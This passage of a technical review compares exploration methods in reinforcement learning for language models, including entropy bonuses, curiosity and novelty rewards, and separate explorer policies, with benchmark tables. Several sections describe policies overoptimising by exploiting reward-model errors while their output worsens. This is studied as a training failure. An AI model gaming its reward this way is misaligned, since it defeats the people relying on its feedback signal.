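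Later results make it doubtful that entropy itself limits performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark even though a method called GTPO had driven its entropy almost to zero early in training. Clip-Cov kept a model of the same size from collapsing for 3,600 steps, but the model's accuracy then fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its responses grew to the length limit.

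An explorer only has to produce one good response among many, so its pass@64 (the chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct) matters more than its accuracy with one answer per problem. DAPO had the highest single-answer accuracy, at 77.2%, but its pass@64 of 92.6% was below EP-GRPO's 94.8% and KL-Cov's 94.0%. Ranking the methods by entropy gave a different order from either measure, so a developer cannot judge an explorer by its entropy alone.

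### Four versions of the bonus

"Entropy bonus" can refer to several changes to training. The explorer's objective uses whole-response entropy, which adds $-\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)$ to the reward of each sampled response. This term equals $\alpha H$ on average. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so longer responses get a larger bonus. If the policy gives every token a probability of one half, a 50-token response gets a bonus of $35\alpha$ and a 100-token response gets $69\alpha$. Training can therefore raise the bonus just by making responses longer.

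A length-normalised bonus, $-\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$, divides by the number of tokens and removes this incentive, but it still favours random text. The bonus averages $2.3\alpha$ if the policy chooses evenly among ten sensible tokens at each step, and $10.8\alpha$ if it chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens.

A token-level entropy bonus is part of the loss instead of the reward. The developer computes the entropy of the whole next-token distribution at each position in a sampled response and adds the average to the objective. On average over sampled responses, the sum of these entropies equals the entropy of the policy's distribution over whole responses. But the usual implementation only makes the next token more random at positions the policy has already reached. It gives an early token no credit for leading to a point where many good continuations are possible.

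The remaining version adds entropy to the advantage, as Cheng and colleagues (2025) do in *Reasoning with Exploration*. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats this as a separate baseline from adding entropy to the loss. The two can have opposite effects, because a larger advantage reinforces the token the policy chose at an uncertain position, which can make that position less uncertain. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that strengthening learning on high-entropy tokens often fails to reliably prevent entropy collapse.

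### More randomness without more ideas

An entropy bonus can push a policy towards senseless tokens, as in the earlier example with 50,000 senseless tokens. *TRE* (2026) gives the vocabulary size of a language model as about 150,000 tokens and notes that one wrong token can spoil the rest of a chain of reasoning. If each token has a 1% chance of being senseless, 59% of 53-token summaries contain no senseless token, but only 0.6% of 512-token solutions do. *TRE* reports a 64.1% drop in performance with a length of 512 and a bonus weight of 0.01.

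Even among sensible tokens, few choices lead to a different approach. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that tokens used for planning or moving between steps have higher entropy than tokens that carry out a step. A bonus applied equally to all tokens also encourages randomness in the middle of a calculation, where only one continuation may be right.

Tuning the weight does not fully solve the problem. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), a larger bonus improved accuracy on a hard problem set but reduced it on an easier one. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy on both sets dropped suddenly and responses became much longer. An explorer has to answer prompts that vary widely in difficulty, so any fixed weight will probably be too large for some and too small for others.

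Some newer methods limit which tokens the bonus applies to. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* proposes AEnt, which computes entropy over a reduced set of tokens and adjusts the bonus's weight during training. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a mask to choose where to apply the bonus, and reports better results than earlier entropy-based methods. In the earlier example with ten sensible tokens and 50,000 senseless ones, a bonus computed over only the ten sensible tokens would not reward the explorer for writing nonsense, but it would still reward ten phrasings of one idea as much as ten different ideas.

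Raising the sampling temperature is a simpler way to get varied text. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer can lower it again before deployment. Because an entropy bonus changes the weights during training, the developer can keep its effects out of the product only by training a separate model. However, a policy trained with the bonus can take reward into account and become more random only where that barely lowers reward, whereas a higher temperature flattens every next-token distribution by the same rule.

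The difference narrows when the model trains on its own high-temperature samples. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* includes a theorem that this training leaves the policy with higher entropy than training on ordinary samples does. The increase may not be enough to prevent entropy collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* cites a finding that a higher temperature only delays it.

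### When the bonus replaces the KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested an entropy bonus with a reward model fitted to human preferences. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset in at most 53 tokens. GPT-4o-mini served as a simulated judge and compared the results with reference summaries. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, with $\beta=0.05$. The others replaced it with a length-normalised entropy bonus, so the reward for each summary was

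$$r_\phi(x,y)-\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

They tried six values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.5, with a single run for each setting.

KL-penalised training worked at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but at the same rate the entropy-regularised runs quickly overoptimised at every model size. The policy learned to score well by exploiting the reward model's errors, while the summaries got worse.

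With a learning rate ten times lower, the 1B model trained stably, and its summaries won more comparisons than those of the supervised baseline (the model before RLHF). But the win rate was similar without the bonus ($\alpha=0$), so the improvement did not depend on it. At 2.8B, no entropy-regularised run beat the baseline, even at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$. The 6.9B model, like the 1B model, was stable at $10^{-7}$. Each setting was run only once, so chance could explain part of this pattern across sizes.

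Entropy rose in the runs that overoptimised and fell in the stable ones. To test whether the bonus contributed to the failures, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, rewarding the policy for low entropy. The 1B model then trained successfully at $10^{-6}$, the rate at which every positive bonus had failed. With a weight of 0.05, it did about as well as KL-penalised training. This is better evidence than the correlation, because only the sign of the term changed. However, the 2.8B model still failed with the sign reversed, so the bonus cannot be the whole explanation.

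Their explanation is that an entropy bonus does not pull a drifting policy back towards familiar text. Suppose the policy gives every token in two 50-token summaries a probability of 1/4. The reference model gives the tokens of the first summary the same probability, but those of the second only 1/400. With $\beta=0.05$, the KL penalty is zero for the first summary and 11.5 points for the second. A length-normalised entropy bonus with the same weight adds 0.07 points to each. If the reward model overrates the second summary by two points, the penalty outweighs the error, but the bonus does nothing to discourage the policy from exploiting it. The reward model was trained on ordinary summaries, so it is most likely to make such errors on text to which the reference model assigns low probability.

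The same entropy objective works better offline. Solving for the reward at its optimum, as in the derivation of DPO, gives a loss that needs no reference model. Çağatan and Akgün show that adding length normalisation and a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses turns this loss into SimPO, an established method for training on a fixed set of preference pairs. They suggest that the fixed pairs and the margin provide some of the stability that a reference model provides in online training. A separate exploration policy generates its own training data, so it would lack the stability that fixed pairs provide.

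The proposed explorer keeps the KL penalty as well as the bonus, so these failures do not test it directly. In the example above, if the rewards were equal, its objective would still score the second summary 11.5 points lower than the first, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The experiments do rule out replacing the penalty with the bonus, and raising $\alpha$ far above $\beta$ moves the explorer towards the objective that failed.

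### Could human labels correct the exploitation?

A defender of separate policies can argue that the explorer is allowed to exploit the reward model, because its purpose includes finding errors that people can then correct. Çağatan and Akgün fitted their reward model before reinforcement learning began, so the policy could keep exploiting the same mistake. In the proposal, human labellers see the explorer's strange summaries and reject them, so the next reward model scores such text lower. The deployed policy then trains on the corrected reward model.

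The experiments above do not test this argument. To test it directly, one would collect labels on an overoptimised explorer's responses, refit the reward model, train a new deployed policy, and compare it with a policy trained on the same number of labels for ordinary responses. Fresh labels alone may not be enough. Asghari and colleagues kept updating their reward model, but without the "affirmative nudge" their policy still collapsed.

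Correcting the reward model this way also uses up labels. If half of the explorer's responses are nonsense and the developer pairs them at random, only a quarter of the pairs compare two sensible responses, so getting as many of these comparisons as before would take four times as many labels. People may also have to reject one kind of nonsense after another as the explorer finds new errors in the reward model. Some of those corrections will be useful, but others will concern text that the deployed policy's own KL penalty would have kept it from writing.

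### Keeping the penalty and rewarding curiosity

In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) kept the KL penalty and added a reward for unfamiliar text. For each token the policy chooses, a small network uses the preceding text and the token to predict the reference model's internal representation of the text with that token added. The prediction error is the curiosity reward. The network keeps learning, so the reward shrinks for text that the policy writes frequently. Only tokens other than the policy's most probable choice, about 20% of the total, can receive the reward.

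The curiosity reward therefore fades with repetition, unlike a fixed entropy bonus. But the network learns which text is familiar, not which preferences are already known, so a strange phrase can receive a curiosity reward even if people have already made clear that they dislike it.

The study trained four models on TL;DR summaries and on instruction following. One baseline, taken from earlier work on finding harmful prompts, rewarded token-level entropy and two measures of dissimilarity between responses. The table shows the summarisation results for two of the models, based on ten responses to each prompt. "Distinct phrases" is the share of word sequences that are not repeats, and "similarity" measures how close the responses are in meaning.

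| Model and training | Distinct phrases | Similarity in meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, before RLHF | 0.404 | 0.538 | -0.52 |
| Gemma-2B, ordinary RLHF | 0.213 | 0.702 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2B, entropy and dissimilarity | 0.236 | 0.696 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2B, curiosity | 0.284 | 0.672 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, before RLHF | 0.367 | 0.550 | -0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary RLHF | 0.172 | 0.697 | 1.14 |
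| Llama-3.2-1B, entropy and dissimilarity | 0.187 | 0.734 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, curiosity | 0.242 | 0.685 | 1.17 |

Curiosity recovered more than a third of the variety in wording that each model had lost in RLHF, with no loss of reward. It recovered only 18% of the lost variety in meaning for Gemma and 8% for Llama. The baseline that included entropy did worse. In three of the four models trained on summaries, it increased the variety of phrases but made the responses more alike in meaning. This would be expected if much of the added entropy went into rewording, but the baseline combined three rewards, and the study did not test entropy alone.

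Raising the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.075 also made responses more diverse but somewhat lowered their reward. This change had a larger effect than raising the training temperature from 0.8 to 1.0. Giving the curiosity reward to every token added little diversity to Gemma's summaries and reduced their reward from 0.95 to 0.88. A developer building an explorer could therefore gain more by carefully choosing which tokens to reward for novelty than by rewarding all of them.

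Curiosity also seemed to speed up learning. With it, Gemma-2B took 2,500 steps instead of 4,640 to reach a reward on the summaries comparable to that of the other methods. This is some evidence that exploration helps a policy find better responses. But the same reward model both trained the policies and measured the reward, and Sun, Chai and colleagues collected no new preferences during training. The gain came from searching more effectively for responses that an existing reward model scored highly, whereas the proposal needs an explorer whose responses improve the reward model.

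## Experiments with the explorer as a separate network

Reinforcement learning researchers used separate policies for exploration and final performance long before they trained language models this way. The older work shows what a separate explorer can contribute and what the final policy needs in order to learn from the explorer's data.

### Precedents from games and robots

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, studied a learner in an unknown environment with $N$ states, such as the squares of a maze. Their algorithm, E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), counts a state as known once the learner has tried every action there often enough to estimate its effects. It then uses those estimates to compute two policies. One maximizes reward within the known states, and the other is rewarded only for leaving them.

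They prove that at least one of the two policies is always worth following. If the best policy within the known states falls short of the best possible return by more than $\alpha$, the exploring policy reaches an unknown state within a fixed number of steps with probability at least $\alpha/G$, where $G$ is the largest possible return. With returns between 0 and 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, this probability is at least 10%. The learner can therefore stop exploring once it knows enough to do well, which a policy with a fixed exploration bonus cannot do. However, the proof requires a number of visits to each state proportional to $N^4$, where $N$ is the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the visits to each by sixteen. For a language model, the states are all the possible beginnings of a text, which are too numerous for the guarantee to have practical value.

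*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, which handles larger environments by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached in a video game. It restores one of them, takes random actions from there, and saves any new situation along with the best route to it. A second phase trains a policy to follow the best routes and then improve on them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, the first phase found routes worth 24,758 points and the trained policy scored 43,791. Across eleven difficult games, the trained policy beat the routes it had learned from in seven, matched them in one and did worse in three. The trained policy can outperform the explorer because the second phase optimises the score more finely and learns from ten exploration runs at once.

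The closest precedent is *Offline Pretraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which trains an explorer to maximise the task reward plus a novelty bonus. When the explorer's budget runs out, the method trains a fresh policy on all the collected data, using the task reward alone. On six simulated tasks with a robot hand and a robot arm in a kitchen, this raised the average score of one standard algorithm from 66.7 to 84.3 (26%) and of another from 65.6 to 75 (14%). Those two baselines had no novelty bonus, so the gains come from both better exploration and the fresh policy. On two walking and running tasks, the baseline did have the bonus and reached the goal in 27.5% of attempts. The fresh policy reached it in 73%, though it also trained more often on the rare successful moves.

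A control experiment shows more directly why the separation helped. Mark and colleagues retrained a policy from scratch on the same data but kept the novelty bonus in its reward, and it did much worse than the policy without the bonus, so retraining from scratch was not enough on its own. In theory, the bonus fades as the explorer sees more of its environment, and the two policies end up the same. But in the two tasks where Mark and colleagues tracked the bonus, it never faded to zero, and in one of them it grew.

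The fresh policy also had to be pessimistic, meaning that its training avoided giving high values to actions that the data did not cover. With an ordinary algorithm on the same data, the value estimates exploded and the policy was useless. A policy that learns from a fixed dataset cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action, as an explorer can.

### How Exploration-Distillation trains its explorer

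Punjwani and Goldblum call their version for language models Exploration-Distillation. The explorer starts as a copy of the base model and trains with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens in successful responses gain probability faster. Its reward for a solution is

$$r_{\text{explorer}} = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + r_{\text{length}},$$

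where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 or -1 and $r_{\text{length}}$ is a penalty of up to one point for solutions that come close to the length limit. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, so only correct solutions earn the novelty bonus. With $\lambda=0.5$, two correct solutions with novelty 0.2 and 0.6 earn 1.1 and 1.3, while a wrong solution earns at most -1 however original it is. When every solution could earn the bonus, training became unstable, because the explorer could raise its reward by writing novel garbage.

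The novelty signal is random network distillation, which *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced for video games. It uses two small networks. The first has random weights that never change, so it turns any input into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the inputs the policy has encountered. Its error becomes small on familiar kinds of input but stays large on unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as a measure of novelty. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained the second network on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it was trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

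A random target avoids a known problem. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what happens next can get stuck watching television static, which never becomes predictable. The random network always gives the same output for the same input, so the target has no noise.

In Exploration-Distillation the input is the language model's internal representation of the solution, taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers and averaged over the tokens. With $f^\star_\ell$ for the fixed network at layer $\ell$, $f_\ell$ for the learning one, $h_\ell$ for the averaged representation and $d$ for the number of outputs,

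$$r_{\text{novelty}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\big\|f^\star_\ell(h_\ell)-f_\ell(h_\ell)\big\|_2 .$$

Like the curiosity reward that Sun, Chai and colleagues used, this bonus shrinks as text becomes familiar, and its strength is hard to control. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) warns that the signal can vanish once the second network has learned to imitate the first on everything, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that how fast it shrinks depends on the details of training. The same $\lambda$ can therefore give the bonus a strong effect in one run and a weak one in another. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of its spread to keep its scale steady, whereas Punjwani and Goldblum use the raw error.

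They also restart both networks for every explorer and every round, so "novel" means unlike what that explorer has already written in that run. Nothing rewards parallel explorers for differing from one another or for avoiding approaches the student has already learned.

### From the explorer's solutions to the student

A filter removes solutions that have a wrong final answer, exceed a token limit or contain repetition loops. It then keeps the shortest remaining solution for each problem, up to 500 solutions per round. The student trains to imitate these solutions in two passes, then trains with DAPO without a novelty bonus. The full method repeats this over several rounds with new problems, and several explorers can run in parallel.

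The comparison holds the amount of reinforcement learning fixed at 300 updates, or 19,200 sampled solutions. The baseline spends all of them on one model, while Exploration-Distillation spends 200 on explorers and 100 on the student. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.4 | 73.8 |
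| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 |
| DAPO, four times the updates | 47.3 | 76.2 |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus added directly | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 |
| Exploration-Distillation, full method | 51.8 | 83.0 |

The full method also beat DAPO on the two other models, by 3.9 points of pass@1 on Qwen3-4B and 5.1 on Ministral-3-3B. The gains in pass@64 were larger, at 6.5 and 12.4 points, so the students solved problems that the baseline almost never solved in 64 attempts.

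However, the scores for two of the baselines follow a pattern that separate training runs would practically never produce. The paper gives scores for three models at seven values of $k$. In all 21 cases, to within 0.01, the score for the novelty bonus added directly equals three quarters of the DAPO score plus one quarter of the base model's, and the score for DAPO with four times the updates equals the average of the DAPO and one-round scores. An error in assembling the table could be the cause, but neither row is good evidence until someone reruns these baselines. Others should be able to do this, since Punjwani and Goldblum say they have released their code and checkpoints.

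The most important comparison for the proposal is with a direct bonus, because it would show whether separation helps or whether a novelty bonus works just as well in a single model. A second experiment offers some support for separation. Punjwani and Goldblum tried direct bonuses with weights from 0.25 to 2, in three runs each, and report that average accuracy fell below DAPO's. Models trained with the direct bonus also scored below the base model on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions, but the student in Exploration-Distillation did not. Punjwani and Goldblum describe the drops as modest and expect larger ones in longer training, which nobody has tested.

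The comparison with plain DAPO is also partly confounded. The student's reinforcement learning used one fifth of the baseline's learning rate. Imitating a model's own filtered solutions before further training is also an established technique, which DeepSeek-R1 used without any novelty bonus. Training an explorer with no novelty bonus ($\lambda=0$), then applying the same filter and later training, would show how much novelty adds to this technique. The diversity results for different weights start at 0.25. Replacing the novelty signal with each of two alternatives gave averages of 47.4 and 48.1 instead of 48.9, so the choice of bonus matters somewhat, but neither alternative was an entropy bonus.

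More than half of the one-round gain over DAPO comes from AIME 2026, a competition for strong school students, where the score rose by 8.6 points. Scores on the other four benchmarks rose by 1.4 to 2.7 points.

### Which stages the gain depends on

Punjwani and Goldblum removed stages one at a time and tested the results on AIME 2024:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 50.05% |
| Imitate unfiltered solutions, then reinforcement learning | 49.79% |
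| Imitate filtered solutions, no reinforcement learning | 49.84% |
| Imitate filtered solutions, then reinforcement learning | 52.76% |

Each model gives 1,920 answers, 64 for each of the benchmark's 30 problems. The first three rows differ by at most five correct answers, so they are effectively equal. The complete procedure gets 52 more answers right than DAPO, which is a more meaningful gap, although chance in sampling and training could account for part of it. If the result holds up, the explorer's data help only after the developer has both removed the bad solutions and let the student practise on its own.

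The filter's quality rules seem to matter as well as correctness. With three explorers, keeping every correct solution gave an average of 48.95% over the five benchmarks, about the same as a single explorer (48.93%). The full filter raised the average to 49.47%.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, found similar evidence about the last stage with a very different kind of explorer. They used tiny networks, called "scouts", that cannot read or write. The scouts learned puzzles such as Sudoku and Sokoban by trial and error, and a program turned their moves into text for a language model to imitate. Imitation alone brought the models' average scores to just above 0.6, and reinforcement learning added nearly 0.2 more. On Sudoku, the success rate rose from 0 to 0.29 with imitation and then to 0.97 with reinforcement learning.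 The scouts had no novelty bonus, so practice in a separate network that takes little compute was valuable even without one. But a scout needs a task with a short list of possible moves, which open-ended writing lacks.

*DoubleFree* (2026) trains one explorer for each subject area and stores the responses the explorers write during training. It then trains a shared student on those responses, using scores computed in advance from the finished explorers. Unlike the students in the two experiments above, this student never generates responses during training. This saves computation, but much of the gain in those experiments came from the student's own practice.

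### How much diversity reaches the student

A novelty bonus can make the explorer's outputs extremely varied, but only part of that variety remains after filtering and the student's training. The next table shows one-round results for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024. "Distinct phrases" is the share of four-word sequences that are not repeats, and "distinct answers" is the average number of different final answers a model gives per problem.

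| Novelty weight $\lambda$ | Explorer: phrases | Explorer: answers | Student: phrases | Student: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.403 | 11.6 | 0.346 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.422 | 12.6 | 0.357 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.478 | 14.4 | 0.363 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.534 | 16.3 | 0.335 | 9.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.550 | 23.6 | 0.283 | 7.9 |

The base model scores 0.311 for phrases and gives 8.9 distinct answers. At $\lambda=0.5$, the explorer gives 3.7 more distinct answers than the base model and the student gives 1.0 more, about a quarter of the explorer's increase. As $\lambda$ rises above 0.75, the explorer becomes more varied but the student becomes less varied, and at $\lambda=2.0$ the student is less varied than the base model.

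One possible reason is that an explorer under strong pressure solves fewer problems, leaving fewer solutions to imitate. The preference for short solutions may also select the plainest ones. The student's figures deserve some caution, because the ratio between its two measures is the same to within 1% at all five weights, even though one counts phrases and the other counts final answers.

More distinct answers are also not clearly better. An AIME problem has only one right answer, so an explorer that gives 23.6 different answers gives at least 22.6 wrong ones. The filter removes all the wrong answers and keeps just one solution per problem, so the student never sees two ways of solving the same problem during imitation. Any variety in its solutions to a single problem has to come from combining approaches it saw on different problems.

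More useful measures come from the full method with several rounds, again for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024. For "approaches", a trained classifier groups the solutions by method, and the number of groups is divided by the number of solutions. "Answer entropy" is low when most samples agree on the final answer.

| Model | Token entropy | Approaches | Answer entropy | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
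| Base model | 0.237 | 0.100 | 1.42 | 8.9 |
| DAPO | 0.251 | 0.096 | 1.37 | 8.5 |
| One round | 0.306 | 0.120 | 1.41 | 9.9 |
| Full method | 0.391 | 0.143 | 1.30 | 9.4 |

With 64 solutions per problem, the number of approaches would rise from about six to nine. The student therefore uses more approaches, while its final answers agree with each other more often. This is the right combination for mathematics, and a single measure of diversity can mislead by obscuring it. Averaged over the three models, the student's variety of approaches nearly reached that of its explorers across rounds, but its variety of phrasing declined.

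Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds worked better than keeping it at 0.5. This agrees with the finding by Sun, Li and colleagues that some models gain more from varied data early in training and from high-quality data later.

The student may keep the variety of correct approaches it learned by imitation partly because its reinforcement learning has no KL penalty. In RLHF, this penalty would normally pull the student back towards the original reference model's mixture of approaches. A developer could avoid this by using the student after imitation as the new reference model, but the reference would then include any flaws the student had copied from the explorer.

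None of these measurements assesses calibration. Lower answer entropy means that the student answers more consistently, but those answers can still be wrong. The existing data could be used to test calibration by treating the share of a problem's 64 samples that give the same answer as the model's confidence in that answer.

### Why preferences make a worse filter

Exploration-Distillation relies on a program that recognises correct answers, both to reward the explorer and to select data for the student. This check can accept a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the novelty bonus tended to make the explorers' reasoning support their answers less well.

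When the feedback is human preferences, the obvious substitute is to keep the responses that a reward model scores highly. Suppose that 1% of an explorer's responses are excellent, and a filter keeps 90% of these. If a program does the filtering and wrongly accepts 0.1% of the bad responses, about 90% of the responses it keeps are excellent. If a reward model does the filtering and wrongly accepts 5%, only about 15% are. The filter has to be more accurate when excellent responses are rarer, and a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar text, which the explorer gets a bonus for writing.

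A cut-off score is also hard to define, because a reward of 2 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. The developer could instead keep an explorer's response if people prefer it to the deployed policy's. One comparison is not enough, because a response that is one point worse still wins 27% of the time. Requiring five wins out of five would reduce that to 0.1%, but would also reject 79% of responses that are one point better and use up to five human labels per test.

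A filter could also take uncertainty into account. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses past comparisons to estimate how far the true reward gap between two responses could be from the predicted gap, and uses this margin as an exploration bonus. A filter could instead accept a response only if its predicted lead over the other response is larger than the margin. But new kinds of response have the widest margins, so this filter would reject most discoveries until people had labelled more responses like them.

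A developer can also apply pessimism when fitting the reward model. The offline version of *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) favours a reward under which the best achievable policy would gain little, chosen from those that explain the labels about equally well. This is the reverse of XPO's optimism and resembles the pessimistic training that Mark and colleagues needed for their robots. An RLHF developer could fit two rewards to the same comparisons, an optimistic one for training the explorer and a pessimistic one for training the deployed policy.

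The original proposal does not need a filter if the developer fits a reward model to the explorer's pairs, because bad responses then serve as examples of what people dislike. But the success of Exploration-Distillation is weaker evidence for that version, because its student learned from good solutions that a program had already checked, and the training runs were on mathematics with models of at most four billion parameters.

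## Experiments with an explorer that shares the deployed model's weights

Punjwani and Goldblum train fully separate networks and pass only filtered solutions between them. Other methods keep the explorer and the deployed policy in one network, which saves memory because the developer doesn't have to train a second full model. The explorer also benefits immediately from anything the deployed policy learns, and its samples stay closer to what the deployed policy would write. *TREK* (2026) uses this closeness to select solutions. A stronger model, or the same model with extra context, proposes solutions, and the student imitates only the verified ones to which it already assigns the highest probability.

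Sharing weights is risky because a reward meant for the explorer can change weights that the deployed policy also uses. If the reward makes the explorer more random, the deployed policy may become more random too.

### Policy Split: a prompt that switches on the explorer

*Policy Split* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far of an explorer trained for entropy. The model receives only the problem in normal mode, and in high-entropy mode it also receives a system prompt with instructions to follow an unusual line of thought and give a correct final answer. The prompt has almost no effect on entropy by itself, so the difference between the modes has to come from training. On Qwen3-8B before any further training, the prompt changed average entropy from 0.45 to 0.43 bits per token (one bit is 0.69 nats).

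For each problem the model writes four solutions in each mode, and a program checks the answers. The normal mode trains with the usual GRPO advantage $A$, which is the solution's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The high-entropy mode gets an addition for each token $o_t$, based on

$$b_t = -\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{HE}}(o_t)-(1-\alpha)\log\pi(o_t),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{HE}}$ and $\pi$ are the token's probabilities in the high-entropy and normal modes. Averaged over tokens that the high-entropy mode samples, this equals

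$$H(\pi_{\mathrm{HE}})+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{HE}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The mode therefore earns more reward for being random and for differing from the normal mode. With $\alpha=0.5$, the setting in the main experiments, entropy counts twice as much as divergence. The KL term has the opposite sign to the one in the original proposal, which penalises the explorer for moving away from the reference model. Policy Split uses no such penalty in either mode.

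Next, training standardises $b_t$ over all tokens in the group to get $B_t$, and computes the high-entropy mode's advantage as

$$\tilde A_t = A+\eta\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(B_t,\,-\frac{|A|}{\kappa},\,\frac{|A|}{\kappa}\Big),\qquad \eta=0.03,\ \kappa=2.$$

If $A=1$ and $B_t=2$, clipping reduces $B_t$ to 0.5 and the advantage becomes 1.015. As written, the formula never changes an advantage by more than 1.5%, so the bonus cannot make training reinforce a wrong solution. When all solutions to a problem get the same reward, every $A$ is zero, and clipping reduces the bonus to zero too. The bonus therefore does not encourage exploration in the high-entropy mode on problems that the model always gets wrong, where a new approach would be most useful.

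Each solution then trains both modes. The normal mode learns from the high-entropy mode's solutions as if it had written them, using the correctness advantage without the bonus. The high-entropy mode learns from the normal mode's solutions with the bonus included. Yao and colleagues expect this to keep the high-entropy mode from drifting into meaningless text. The update uses no importance weights to correct for which mode wrote a solution.

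### How much exploration reaches the normal mode

The table gives average accuracy in percent, followed by entropy in bits, on benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.1 / 0.42 | 70.0 / 0.47 | 73.9 / 0.45 |
| GRPO | 55.9 / 0.41 | 70.0 / 0.47 | 74.3 / 0.44 |
| GRPO with entropy in the advantage | 56.7 / 0.84 | 71.0 / 0.68 | 74.5 / 0.61 |
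| Policy Split, normal mode | 56.8 / 0.82 | 71.8 / 0.61 | 75.2 / 0.70 |
| Policy Split, high-entropy mode | 53.2 / 0.89 | 70.5 / 0.79 | 71.5 / 0.88 |

The third row is the most important comparison because it adds an entropy bonus without splitting the policy. Policy Split beats it by less than 0.1 points on the smallest model and by about 0.7 on the other two. The table's significance tests compare Policy Split with the original models, which are easier to beat. Sharing solutions without the entropy bonus did not help either. On the smallest model, GRPO scored 55.9% with or without shared solutions.

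The normal mode gets no reward for entropy, yet on the 8B model its entropy is 0.26 bits higher than after GRPO. This increase is 59% as large as the high-entropy mode's, compared with 85% on the 1.7B model. Some of it must come through the shared weights and some may come through the shared solutions, but no run kept the two modes while turning off sharing, so we don't know how much comes from each.

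When Yao and colleagues strengthened the bonus on the 1.7B model by raising $\eta$ from 0.03 to 0.10, the normal mode's accuracy dropped from 56.8% to 49.2% and its entropy rose to 1.54 bits, even though only the high-entropy mode received the bonus. A separate explorer could become this random without directly changing the deployed policy's weights.

Creative writing shows a different pattern. GPT-5 rated stories that the 8B model wrote for thirteen prompts, and a separate measure compared the wording of the eight stories written for each prompt:

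| Model | Creativity | Originality | Difference in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 48.6 | 60.3 |
| Policy Split, normal mode | 57.9 | 48.5 | 61.7 |
| Policy Split, high-entropy mode | 62.5 | 55.3 | 65.3 |

The high-entropy mode scored 4.8 points higher on creativity than the original model, and the normal mode scored 0.2 points higher. About a quarter of the gain in varied wording reached the normal mode. Most of the creative variety therefore stayed in the explorer, although much of the token-level randomness on the other tasks also reached the normal mode. Two other judges also rated the high-entropy mode most creative, though DeepSeek-V3 scored it only 0.8 points above the original model.

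The story test lacks a control, because nobody scored stories that the original model wrote under the high-entropy system prompt. The prompt's request for unusual perspectives might raise a creativity score without any training.

The high-entropy mode looks better as a source of training data than its average accuracy suggests. With the 8B model, at least one of eight answers was right for 86.5% of problems in high-entropy mode, compared with 84.9% in normal mode. But two of the four benchmark groups in this average are multiple-choice. Eight random guesses among four options would include the right answer 90% of the time, so part of the improvement could come from answers that are more varied but no better.

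Sharing weights also means that the explorer is deployed along with the model. A reworded high-entropy prompt, unseen in training, still raised the 8B model's entropy from 0.70 to 0.79 bits and lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with a 1.2-point drop for the GRPO model. A user who asks for unconventional thinking could therefore trigger some of the explorer's behaviour by accident.

### A removable head

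Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, block this route by keeping the exploration reward away from the shared weights. A language model computes an internal representation $h$ of the text so far, and an output layer turns it into a score for every possible next token. R²PO adds a small second network, the rollout head, which adjusts those scores:

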